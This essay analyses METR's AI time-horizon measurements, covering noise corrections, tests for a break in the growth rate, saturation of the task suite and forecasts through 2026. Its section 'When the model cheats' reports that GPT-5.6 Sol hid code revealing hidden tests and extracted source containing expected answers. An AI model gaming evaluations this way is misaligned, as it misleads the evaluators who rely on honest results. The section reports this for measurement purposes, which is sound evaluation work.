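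The last step is an extrapolation, because nobody can test the method on data without noise. Even in METR's simulations, adding the same amount of noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes lengthened the time horizon by 150%. METR says the correction could reduce the best models' time horizons by about 30%, but that anything from 0% to 60% is possible.

METR repeated the correction with several success curves and with private tasks only. These are the results for Opus 4.6, with the first column calculated from the percentage changes that METR reports:

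| Success curve | All tasks, uncorrected | All tasks, noise removed | Private tasks, noise removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (METR's own) | 12.0 hours | 7 h 38 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Logistic, at most 99.5% success | about 11 hours | 7 h 4 min | 5 h 9 min |
| Weibull | about 11 hours | 6 h 49 min | 5 h 13 min |
| Logistic, shared slope | about 8.4 hours | 7 h 51 min | 5 h 36 min |

The correction reduces the disagreement between the curves from more than three hours to about one hour at most. The shared-slope estimate changes least, by 6%, probably because noise in the task lengths makes a model's curve look flatter than it is, and a shared slope limits how much any one model's curve can flatten. This is another reason to favor the shared slope and to suspect that 12 hours is too high. But the agreement doesn't show that seven or eight hours is correct, because all four rows rely on the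 same guess about the size of the errors.

According to METR, errors in task lengths made no substantial difference to the time horizons of models before Opus 4.5, so they affect only the last few months of the trend. They also shorten 80% time horizons by perhaps 20%, but for old and new models alike, so the slope of the 80% trend stays about the same.

METR also tried removing the weights for similar tasks and, separately, the SWAA tasks. Each change altered the results by less than 10%. METR didn't get to modelling a task's difficulty for AI separately from the time it takes people, or accounting for people who failed a task.

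### Why short periods depend so much on the last model

Nearly every change in METR's note shortens the newest models' time horizons more than those of older models. How much these changes affect the doubling time depends on how far back the trend goes.

The time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, doubling 7.7 times in 1,059 days, or once every 138 days. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a time horizon of 60 minutes, to Opus 4.6, it doubled 3.6 times in 346 days, or once every 97 days. If Opus 4.6's time horizon were 35% shorter, the largest reduction METR got from other success curves, both periods would have 0.6 fewer doublings. That is 8% of the doublings since GPT-4 but 17% of those since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the doubling time would rise from 138 to 150 days over the longer period and from 97 to 117 days over the shorter one.

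The same calculation for the other estimates gives:

| Time horizon of Opus 4.6 | Doubling time from GPT-4 | Doubling time from Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| 14.5 hours (first reported) | 133 days | 90 days |
| 12 hours (penalty removed) | 138 days | 97 days |
| 9 hours (no failures on short tasks) | 146 days | 109 days |
| 8.4 hours (shared slope) | 148 days | 113 days |
| 7.8 hours (35% shorter) | 150 days | 117 days |
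| 7.2 hours (private tasks only) | 153 days | 122 days |
| 5.3 hours (private tasks, noise removed) | 163 days | 143 days |

These illustrations use two points each and mix values from before and after the correction. The time horizons for GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from METR's January list, which still included the penalty. Removing it should raise GPT-4's time horizon slightly. If that were 4 minutes instead of 3.5, the doubling time from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, with a 12-hour time horizon for Opus 4.6, would be 141 days instead of 138. METR fits its actual trend line to many models, so an error in one matters less than it does here, but most of the modelling changes shift the time horizons of several recent models in the same direction.

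The last column covers the period in which growth was supposedly fastest. On TH1.1, the time horizon doubled every 174 days between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If Opus 4.6's time horizon is 12 hours, growth after Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about 80% faster than that. If it is 35% shorter, growth was about 50% faster, and with the lowest value in the table, only about 20% faster. Modelling choices that METR considers reasonable can therefore remove most of the speed-up after February 2025.

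They don't return growth to the seven-month trend, however. If time horizons had doubled every 196 days since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, matching the long-run rate, Opus 4.6 would have a time horizon of about 3.4 hours. That is below every estimate in METR's note and below 5.3 hours, the lower limit of the confidence interval for Opus 4.6. The long-run rate fits only if Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also much better than measured. If its time horizon was 106 minutes, the upper limit of its interval, the same rate would put Opus 4.6 at six hours. It is possible that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was underestimated and Opus 4.6 overestimated, but not very likely, because a task suite that happens to be too easy or too hard tends to shift both estimates in the same direction.

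Changing the tasks could affect the estimate more than any of these choices. METR's David Rein wrote on Twitter, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." His colleague Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the original estimate of 14.5 hours to eight or 20. Measured from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, eight hours would imply a doubling time of 115 days, and 20 hours would imply 80 days.

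Lee concludes that nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration of the last few months is real or a statistical artifact. He is right about a period that short. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 73 days apart. The doubling time between them was 56 days on the full suite, but 131 days on private tasks alone, assuming Opus 4.5's time horizon stayed at 4.9 hours on those tasks.

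## February to October 2026: statistical tests for a change in the growth rate

On both of METR's task suites, the chart of time horizons bends upwards around 2024. The growth rate may have changed once and then stayed at its new level, it may be rising continuously, or growth may have been steady and measurement error produced the bend. During 2026, several people outside METR tested these possibilities on its public data. Most found that a single exponential fits poorly from 2023 on, but they disagree about what should replace it.

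With h for the time horizon and t for the release date, the main candidates are:

One exponential: log h = a + bt

Two exponentials with a break at date T: log h = a + bt + c × max(0, t − T)

Superexponential growth: log h = a + bt + ct², with c > 0

With a break, the growth rate is b before date T and b + c afterwards. In the last formula, it rises by the same amount every year, and in some other superexponential formulas it rises even faster. All of these can look alike over a few years of data, but their forecasts are very different, because the doubling time stays at its new value after a break and keeps getting shorter under superexponential growth.

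### Fit and the penalty for extra parameters

The second and third formulas include the first as a special case (c = 0), so they always fit at least as well. To make the comparison fair, statisticians add a penalty for each extra parameter. One common score is the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = n log(RSS/n) + k log n

Here n is the number of AI models, k the number of parameters, and RSS the sum of the squared distances between the points and the curve. A lower score is better. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is the same except that it adds 2 per parameter instead of log n.

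We can try this on the seven record-setting models since 2023 that METR measured on both suites, from the first GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5. I.e., three curves, with the break placed at the release of GPT-4o in May 2024 and errors measured in doublings:

| Curve | Parameters | RSS, TH1 | BIC, TH1 | RSS, TH1.1 | BIC, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One exponential | 2 | 2.05 | −4.7 | 4.60 | 1.0 |
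| Superexponential (quadratic) | 3 | 0.55 | −12.0 | 1.97 | −3.1 |
| Two exponentials | 4 | 0.14 | −19.6 | 0.79 | −7.5 |

A model with two exponentials scores best on both suites, and a model with one exponential scores worst. The change in growth rate therefore doesn't come from METR's change of tasks in January 2026. On TH1.1, the doubling time falls from about 520 days before the break to 88 days after it, and on TH1 it falls from about 500 days to 115.

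Seven points are very few for fitting a curve with four parameters, but people who used more of METR's models got the same ranking. The LessWrong post *I didn't see any METR graph extrapolations* compares the three curves by AIC and finds that two exponentials fit best, with a break in March 2024 for the 50% time horizon and April 2024 for the 80% one. Another LessWrong post, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, uses BIC and also finds that two exponentials fit better than one.

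These comparisons work only if all the curves are fitted to the logarithm of the time horizon. If we fitted them to minutes instead, a 10% error on Opus 4.5's 320 minutes would count far more than a 100% error on GPT-4's 3.5 minutes, so the newest model would largely determine which curve fits best.

### Choosing the break date after seeing the data

A commenter on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* objected that an extra parameter can always improve the fit. The author replied that BIC penalizes extra parameters. This only partly answers the objection, because BIC treats the break date as an ordinary parameter even though the fitting program tries many dates and keeps the best one.

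Climate researchers have the same problem when they ask whether global warming sped up. As *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026) explains, splitting a series in two can never make the fit worse. When there is no break, an ordinary test of one date chosen in advance still finds one 5% of the time, and at least one of ten independent tests does so 40% of the time. Tests of neighboring dates overlap, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%. The standard solution, which neither LessWrong post uses, is to take the largest test statistic over all candidate dates and compare it with a stricter threshold.

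A significant result can reject a single exponential, but it would still not establish that the growth rate changed on a particular date. The climate paper proves that a break test will almost certainly find a break in a smoothly accelerating trend if the series is long enough.

The break date is also uncertain. Another commenter, who had worked with this kind of regression for years, expected it to vary by several months. The post's author repeatedly dropped a random fifth of the models and refitted the curve. The median break date was late April 2024, and half of the dates fell between late February and early May. The earliest 5% were at or before the start of 2023. The latest dates cluster around 11 May 2024, almost exactly when OpenAI released GPT-4o.

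*AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research organization Epoch AI, puts the break in METR's time horizons later, in October 2024, with 40% faster growth afterwards. So the analyses place the break in 2024, but their dates differ by half a year, and their estimates of its size differ much more.

This is partly because growth was unusually slow just before the break. In the seven-model fit, the period before the break contains only GPT-4o and the two versions of GPT-4, whose time horizons on TH1.1 hardly differ. The doubling time of 520 days for that period is a poor baseline for judging later growth, because time horizons had doubled every 222 days between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

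Growth after the stall seems to have done more than catch up with the old trend, because later models' time horizons were well above it. Extending the line from GPT-2 through GPT-4 to November 2025 predicts a time horizon of 76 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on TH1.1, but METR measured 320 minutes, with a lower limit of 170. For Claude Opus 4.6, the same line predicts about 96 minutes. METR's estimate was 12 hours, and the lowest estimate in its March analysis was 5.3 hours.

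The evidence against catching up is weaker on TH1, the old suite. GPT-4 has a longer time horizon on TH1 than on the new suite, so the old trend is steeper and predicts 156 minutes for Opus 4.5. That is about half the measured 289 minutes but inside the confidence interval, which starts at 110 minutes. Catching up could therefore explain the TH1 results, at least up to the end of 2025, although it is a poor explanation for the results on the new suite.

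### Predicting later models

We can also compare curves by fitting each one to earlier AI models and checking how well it predicts later ones, instead of penalizing parameters. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) does this with METR's TH1.1 data. It compares eight curves, including a single exponential, two exponentials with a break, and several superexponential curves. It first fits each curve to the models released up to January 2024, then adds one model at a time, refits, and measures the prediction error for all models released in the following six months.

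A single exponential since 2023 did worse than the faster-growing curves. Across METR's data and two other measures, the best predictions came from separate trends for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, and for all other models. The trend for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as fast. Several superexponential curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI says it can't determine a precise growth rate.

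This is better evidence than a good fit to the whole series, because models left out of the fit can't influence the curve. Some hindsight remains, because Epoch AI decided in 2026 to separate reasoning models from the rest, when it already knew that the later models had done well. It also notes that the distinction isn't clear-cut, since companies changed several things about their models within a few months.

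Epoch AI checked its ranking by leaving out individual models to see whether another curve would rank first. It calls this an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test. It also compared the later growth with a single trend from 2023, so the slow growth of 2023 and early 2024 makes the acceleration look larger here too.

The most extreme candidate is a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a fixed date. The LessWrong post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* uses AIC to argue for hyperbolic growth in a different measure from METR's time horizon. This measure compares AI with humans, who also fail more often on longer tasks, instead of requiring the same success rate at every task length. According to the post, METR's time horizon is probably growing exponentially.

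### Errors that models share

All these tests depend on how accurately METR has measured the differences between models. An uncertainty of a factor of two in each time horizon seems too large to say much about the growth rate over a single year, but many of the errors are shared. We can write the measured value for each model as

measured log h = true log h + s + e,

where s is an error common to all models and e is specific to one model. When we subtract one model's value from another's, s cancels. The slope of the trend and the size of any break depend only on such differences.

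The shared part is probably large, because Kwa and colleagues found that different models mostly pass and fail the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73.

Here is how much this could matter for the 5.3-fold growth on TH1.1 between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, which gives a doubling time of 113 days. Suppose each value has a 95% range of a factor of two either way:

| Correlation between the two errors | 95% range for growth | 95% range for the doubling time |
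|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 2.0-fold to 14-fold | 71 to 273 days |
| 0.75 | 3.3-fold to 8.7-fold | 87 to 160 days |

The data are compatible with the long-run doubling time of 196 days if the errors are independent, but not if their correlation is 0.75. The 0.75 is only an illustration, because nobody has published the correlation between the errors themselves. METR's intervals don't show it either, because METR resamples the tasks separately for each model. For the same reason, two overlapping intervals don't show how uncertain the difference between the models is.

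Errors in the lengths of the longest tasks don't cancel, because they affect only the newest models. They can look just like a break or superexponential growth, and can make the evidence for a break seem stronger than it is. The usual tests treat each model's distance from the trend line as independent of the others'. If the same few long tasks raise the time horizons of four recent models, those models count as four pieces of evidence for faster growth when there is only one. Because models share errors, we can be more confident in the slope over a range of tasks that METR measures well, but less confident in a bend near the end of the suite.

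### A Bayesian reanalysis

In February 2026, Jonas Moss published a reanalysis on LessWrong, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*. Instead of following METR's two steps, Moss estimated everything together with a model from educational testing, in which the chance of success is

p = σ(a(θ − d)).

Here θ is the ability of the AI model, d is the difficulty of the task, and a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a human needs, but each task also has a random deviation. These deviations are large enough that a ten-minute task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for AI as a typical task of about 47 minutes.

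Ability follows a curve over time, again with a random deviation for each AI model. Moss tried four curves: linear (which makes the time horizon exponential), quadratic, a power law, and an S-shaped curve that levels off. All four fit TH1.1 about equally well. Their ELPD-LOO scores, which measure how well a statistical model predicts results left out of the fit, differed by at most about six points. The Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, was 0.067 for all four.

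The linear curve gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% credible interval of 3.7 to 5.1. This is about 131 days, the same as METR's own estimate for models since 2023. But the forecasts differ by years. These are the average dates at which the time horizon reaches one month and 125 years:

| Curve for ability | One month (95% interval) | 125 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028–May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031–October 2033) |
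| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027–October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028–March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027–January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028–January 2033) |

The S-shaped curve almost never reaches either threshold. Moss concludes that the choice between the curves depends mostly on what someone believed before seeing the data. The power law could have bent either way, and it bent upwards, so Moss sees no support for growth slower than exponential. Moss also tried a curve with a singularity, where the time horizon becomes infinite on a certain date. The data barely changed the estimate of that date from the one implied by Moss's prior assumptions.

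The similar scores are weaker evidence than they seem. ELPD-LOO usually leaves out one result at a time, such as one AI model's attempts at one task. If Moss's calculation does too, the model's results on other tasks already show how able it is, so the curve over time hardly affects the prediction of the missing result. Even a badly wrong curve could then score nearly as well as an accurate one. Epoch AI's method, which predicts the results of models released later, is a much stricter test of the curves. It rejects a single exponential since 2023 but, like Moss's analysis, leaves several kinds of faster growth possible.

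Moss also didn't test for a break, because fitting two lines would have taken too much computing time, but does mention a visible kink at the models before Claude 3.5 Sonnet that a smooth curve fits poorly. Korenblit later added a break to Moss's model. The estimated break was in early 2024, and the slope of ability rose from 0.41 to 3.14. When Korenblit weighted the two models to get the best combined predictions, the one with a break got 64% of the weight and the one with a single line got 36%. Korenblit calls this "a lean, not a clear win".

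People connected to METR replied mostly to another of Moss's claims, that METR overstates 80% time horizons by about a factor of ten. Moss distinguishes a task of typical difficulty for its length from a randomly chosen task of that length. If some tasks are far harder than others of the same length, a model can have an 80% chance of passing the typical task but pass far fewer than 80% of all tasks of that length. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimates an 80% time horizon of 21 minutes for typical tasks and 0.8 minutes for randomly chosen ones, compared with METR's estimate of 15 minutes.

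Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR and wrote its March note on modelling choices, had built a similar Bayesian model. He agreed that the second definition is right, but his 80% time horizons were about twice as long as METR's, while Moss's were much shorter. Barry suspected that Moss's were too short because Moss treated guessed task lengths like timed ones. A task with a badly guessed length then looks unusually hard or easy for AI, which makes difficulty seem to vary more than it does. Barry had calculated time horizons using only tasks with human baselines. He was surprised that critics didn't discuss the guessed lengths more.

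This dispute matters little for the growth rate because, as Moss points out, the choice of definition shifts the whole trend up or down without changing its slope much. Barry didn't challenge the claim that the data can't distinguish between the curves.

Thomas Kwa of METR questioned how far Moss's result extends, because Moss had originally used only the TH1.1 data and METR has results going back to GPT-2. Kwa guessed that a single exponential and a slightly superexponential power law would fit the whole period best. Moss then added the older models, and the scores of the four curves were even closer, within about three points of each other.

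### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Moss kept METR's assumption that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and he checked it and saw little curvature. In their October 2026 paper, Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty stays flat for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, which challenges that assumption.

Their simpler method replaces log t in METR's formula with a flexible curve f, called a spline, which is the same for all AI models:

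log(p/(1 − p)) = α − βf(log t)

Each AI model has its own ability α, while all models share β. The fuller method also gives each task and each family of tasks its own deviation, and it accounts for the similarity between repeated attempts. In METR's data, 83% of the sets of attempts by one model at one task are all passes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent. Eight attempts at a task therefore provide much less information than eight separate tests.

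Nguyen and Fithian checked the curve by dividing the 79 task families into five groups and predicting each group from the other four. Both methods predicted better than METR's formula with a shared slope on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement comes from AI models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For most individual models, the difference is too small to distinguish from zero, so the evidence for the flat stretch comes mainly from pooling the models.

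A flat stretch in f could make steady progress look like a burst. The time horizon h is the task length at which f(log h) = α/β. If α/β rises at a constant speed, the growth rate of h is that speed divided by the slope of f, so a small gain in ability raises the time horizon a lot where f is nearly flat.

Suppose ability improves at a constant pace that normally doubles the time horizon every seven months, and that f is a quarter as steep between 2 and 30 minutes as elsewhere. Going from 2 to 30 minutes takes 3.9 doublings, which would normally take 27 months. With the flatter curve, it takes only seven. The chart would show a sudden acceleration, then a return to the old rate, even though ability improved at the same pace throughout.

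Frontier models crossed this range between 2023 and early 2025, so the flat stretch might explain the bend, though Nguyen and Fithian don't propose this. Their methods don't use release dates, and they write that they do not challenge the exponential growth.

It also doesn't match the timing very well. Steady progress should have carried models quickly through the whole range, but the time horizon rose only from 3.5 to 5 minutes in the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It then rose twelvefold in the nine months to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If large gains in minutes took little improvement in ability in this range, the 2024 jump is less impressive, but the small gain before GPT-4o means that ability hardly improved during those 14 months.

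METR's published time horizons are also less distorted than they would have to be for this argument to hold, since they match Nguyen and Fithian's rescaled ability scores with an R² of 0.996. The extra burst would appear mainly in time horizons recalculated with their curve, but METR's chart shows a bend without that recalculation.

The growth during 2025 is the clearest test, because by then the best models had time horizons above 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian find a nearly straight relationship again. If the flat stretch had caused the whole acceleration, growth should have fallen back to about one doubling every seven months. The doubling time did rise, from 80 days between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 113 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, but that is still only about half the 222 days measured between GPT-2 and GPT-4. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons* reports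 a similar doubling time of about 3.5 months for the most recent models.

So the flat stretch may explain some of the very fast growth in 2024, but not the growth that followed. This conclusion depends on the lengths of the longer tasks, which Nguyen and Fithian take as given, though most lengths above eight hours are guesses. They also warn that difficulty could again rise unusually slowly or quickly with length on tasks longer than those in TH1.1, so the pattern they found up to 30 hours may not hold beyond that.

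## May to November 2026: models beyond the longest tasks, and a new set of longer tasks

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and put the model's time horizon at 16 hours or more. It included the notice "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* repeated METR's caution that results at this level are noisy.

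In August, the chart on METR's page still had no model newer than Mythos, and the page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. METR says that its capacity is limited and that it publishes a result once a model is public and it has an estimate it can stand behind. Such estimates get harder to make as models improve, so a trend line through the published results may leave out some of the strongest recent models.

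### Why a time horizon becomes unstable

METR's success curve can be rearranged to give the time horizon h from a model's success rate p on tasks of one length t:

h = t × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β).

Suppose the longest tasks in a suite take 16 hours. These are the time horizons, in hours, that different success rates on them imply:

| Success rate on 16-hour tasks | Time horizon, β = 1 | Time horizon, β = 0.6 |
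|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 | 16 |
| 60% | 24 | 31 |
| 70% | 37 | 66 |
| 80% | 64 | 161 |
| 90% | 144 | 623 |

If there are ten such tasks, each row is one more task passed. The eighth pass adds 27 hours to the time horizon when β is 1, and 95 hours when β is 0.6, roughly the slope for Claude Opus 4.6. A model that passes all ten has no finite time horizon, because the formula divides by zero.

The slope matters so much here because nothing beyond 16 hours constrains the curve.

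TH1.1 was close to this state in February. *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), a post by METR's Ajeya Cotra on the blog *Planned Obsolescence*, counts 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that should take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four of those reliably. That left only five that no model had solved. Cotra calls the suite nearly saturated and says it is very hard to tell different levels of capability apart in this range.

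The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 shows how hard its time horizon is to measure. It runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of 12.5, or 3.6 doublings. That is 16 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days, and almost two years at the long-run rate of one every 196 days. Anthropic and OpenAI release new models every few months, so the interval covers more progress than usually separates one model from the next.

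Much of the error in the time horizon estimates is shared across models, so METR can often still tell which of two models is better. The size of the gap is harder to estimate when both pass nearly every task, because it then depends on a few long tasks, and the formula can turn the results on those into a small or a very large ratio between the two horizons.

### When the model cheats

METR (2026) next started its usual evaluation on TH1.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested on ReAct, one of its standard scaffolds.

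METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In its intermediate submissions for one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code that revealed the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

There are three obvious ways to score such attempts, and near the end of a suite they give very different results. Take a model that makes 20 attempts at 16-hour tasks, passing ten honestly, passing four by cheating and failing six. With β at 0.6, its time horizon is 16 hours if the cheating counts as failure, 37 hours if METR leaves those attempts out, and 66 hours if they count as passes. (This is an invented example, but it needs only four attempts to produce a fourfold range.)

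None of the three ways to score cheating is clearly right. Counting it as success gives credit for the wrong skill. Counting it as failure, METR's usual practice, assumes the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, and sometimes it could have. Leaving the attempts out probably skews the remaining ones toward easier tasks, because a model has more reason to cheat on tasks it finds hard.

The choice would hardly affect the measured growth rate if all models cheated equally often. If newer models cheat more, scoring cheating as failure makes recent growth look slower, and any cheating that METR misses makes it look faster. METR searches the transcripts for cheating by hand, with keywords and with language models, and several people review whatever is flagged. METR says the prompts in the scaffold can also affect how often a model cheats, so some of the difference between models may come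 from those prompts.

### Is 50% too low a bar?

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it a red herring to claim, as some readers did, that the Mythos result meant nobody could measure the limits of AI any more. He accepts that Mythos solves nearly all of METR's tasks, but only at what he calls an arbitrary 50% success level. At an 80% level, the same tasks leave plenty of room to measure progress, and at 95% they leave more. In his view, reliability is the main weakness of generative AI, and a chart based on 50% success doesn't address it.

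Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts Mythos's 80% time horizon at about four hours. He is right that this leaves headroom in TH1.1, which has plenty of longer tasks.

But a time horizon at a higher success rate is also hard to measure. If β is 1, the 95% time horizon is a nineteenth of the 50% one, so a model with 16 hours at 50% would have about 50 minutes at 95%. If β is 0.6, it would have seven minutes. METR gives similar reasons for not publishing a 99% time horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones, for which it is hard to get reliable human times. A few broken tasks could also change the result a lot, because even a perfect model would score only 99% if one task in a hundred were faulty.

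Marcus's objection also concerns the length of the time horizons more than their growth rate, since the 50% and 80% horizons grew about equally fast over the first six years. METR expects a similar trend at higher success rates, though the 50% and 80% horizons had diverged by late 2025 with Claude Opus 4.5.

He also objects to extrapolating the trend. A baby that doubles its weight in four months won't weigh a trillion pounds as an adult, and he expects limits on energy, chips or training methods to end this exponential growth too. He may well be right, but that wouldn't show whether growth sped up before reaching any limit.

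### The longer tasks of November 2026

Measuring higher 50% time horizons required longer tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already linked the need for new tasks to the rapid advance of AI capabilities. In April, Lee expected harder tasks to restore some precision, but considered it a deeper problem that METR's tasks are tidier than most real work.

In its update of 20 November, METR tried to deal with both problems. The title of the update, by Kinniment and colleagues, says that capabilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure". The new suite, TH2, contains much longer tasks, and METR also tested models on open-ended work that depends on judgement.

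Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays the main results from the news site The Information. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks frontier models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months (about 110 days), which is about tenfold growth per year.

METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. Faisal and Newsroom America both write that its original chart showed a doubling every four months, which makes the new figure of 3.6 months look like the old trend continuing. Four months is close to the later estimate for models since 2023, so the new figure continues the recent trend but is nearly twice as fast as the long-run one.

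Faisal's article gives no starting date for the 3.6 months and no confidence interval, and the starting date matters a great deal. OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September 2026. If we take a working week as 40 hours and draw lines to Astra from earlier models, using METR's TH1 value for GPT-2 and its TH1.1 values for the others, we get:

| First model | Released | Time horizon | Doubling time to GPT-6 Astra |
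|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | 171 days |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 135 days |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 95 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 104 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 121 days |

A doubling time of 110 days is therefore about what we would expect from a trend line that starts in 2024 or 2025, but too short for one that starts with GPT-2.

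The table doesn't show that growth kept speeding up. The doubling time was 97 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6 and 121 days from Opus 4.6 to Astra. This would fit a single break in 2024 better than superexponential growth, but the last interval is short. If Opus 4.6's time horizon was 8.4 hours, as METR's analysis with a shared slope suggested, the second doubling time falls to 93 days.

### How far the task lengths can be trusted

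Faisal reports that the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates, as they already were for the longest tasks in TH1.1. Measuring the times instead would be very expensive, because timing three people on a 40-hour task takes three working weeks in total if all of them succeed.

If METR's estimates for long tasks are consistently double the true lengths, Astra's time horizon is really 20 hours, and the doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 129 days instead of 104. If they are four times the true lengths, the doubling time is 167 days. It would match the long-run rate of 196 days only if Astra's time horizon were about seven hours, less than a fifth of the reported length. An error that large in one direction seems unlikely, but a smaller one could remove a good part of the speed-up.

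A reanalysis from the end of November suggests that the growth rate is more reliable than the time horizons themselves. METR treats each task's length as known exactly, even if it rests on two successful attempts or on a guess. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in task lengths through to the final results, which widened the models' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people moved the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. But the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

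Taking failed human attempts into account raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%. Even if the oldest model were at one end of this range and the newest at the other, the growth between them would change by only a fifth of a doubling.

METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that ErnestScribbler couldn't test. Stronger people would finish faster, so the long tasks would look too short compared with the short ones. METR's estimates of the newest models' time horizons would then be too low, and the true growth would be faster than its chart shows. This bias would push in the opposite direction from the one caused by overestimated guesses, and nobody knows which is larger.

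### What the new tasks can say about earlier growth

Longer tasks are useful only for measuring models that might pass them. GPT-4, with a time horizon of about four minutes and a β of 0.8, has a predicted 0.6% chance of passing a 40-hour task. METR would learn almost nothing from running it on every such task in the suite, beyond confirming that it fails. The estimate of growth between 2019 and 2024 therefore still depends on the same short tasks.

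By contrast, the curve for Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, gives it about a 22% chance of passing a 40-hour task, so results on a few dozen tasks of that length would help a lot in estimating its true time horizon. Results for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on the new tasks would be the best available check on whether growth that winter was as fast as TH1.1 showed.

Without them, a line from TH1.1 results to TH2 results has the same weakness as METR's earlier stitched series. Any difference in difficulty between the two suites looks like a change in growth. GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% when METR switched from TH1 to TH1.1. If the switch to TH2 raised or lowered Astra's time horizon by a factor of 1.5, the doubling time since Opus 4.6 could be anything from 90 to 182 days. Over the whole period since GPT-4, the same error would change the doubling time only from 135 days to 127 or 144.

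So the update is evidence that fast growth lasted into the autumn of 2026. It adds little about when the growth sped up.

### A forecast that leaned on the long-run trend

The finding that fast growth lasted is still useful for checking earlier predictions. On 14 January 2026, when the record was Opus 4.5's time horizon of about five hours, Cotra forecast what the longest time horizon would be at the end of the year. She started from the long-run trend, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and raised her median to 24 hours because the recent trend might be faster. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were about 15 and 40 hours.

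She gave this up within weeks, after METR published its result for Opus 4.6. Her post says she doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. She gave more weight to the 14 long tasks that Opus 4.6 could solve and to reports of AI agents writing a browser or a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. She no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months, and her new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours.

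We can compare the growth rates that were available to her by starting each from Opus 4.5's corrected time horizon of 4.9 hours:

| Doubling time | Early February 2026 | Early September 2026 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 212 days (METR's first estimate) | 6 hours | 12 hours | 18 hours |
| 131 days (TH1.1, models since 2023) | 7 hours | 22 hours | 41 hours |
| 89 days (TH1.1, models since 2024) | 9 hours | 44 hours | 112 hours |
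| Measured by METR | 12 hours (Opus 4.6) | about 40 hours (GPT-6 Astra) | – |

The growth rate since 2024 gave by far the best prediction of Astra's time horizon. The long-run rate predicted less than a third of the actual figure. Astra had also reached the 80th percentile of Cotra's earlier forecast with almost four months of the year left. It is too early to judge her revised forecast. A time horizon of 40 hours that doubles every 110 days would reach about 85 hours at the end of December.

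This is a better test than most of the statistical ones, because Cotra wrote down her forecast before the models existed. But it is one forecast about one record, and the switch to new tasks happened between the forecast and the result. The forecast also started from Opus 4.5, which was measured as above the trend line. If Opus 4.5 had been overestimated, the long-run trend would have looked even worse.

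### Whether a task of several weeks is still one task

Cotra also doubts that the measure is still meaningful at these lengths, because longer tasks are easier to divide into shorter ones. Five people can't usefully share an hour of debugging. A day's work on a small browser game is a little easier to divide, but the pieces keep affecting each other. A month's work on a larger program splits fairly well into parts, given a plan for fitting them together, and most projects that take several person-years are really many tasks of a few weeks each.

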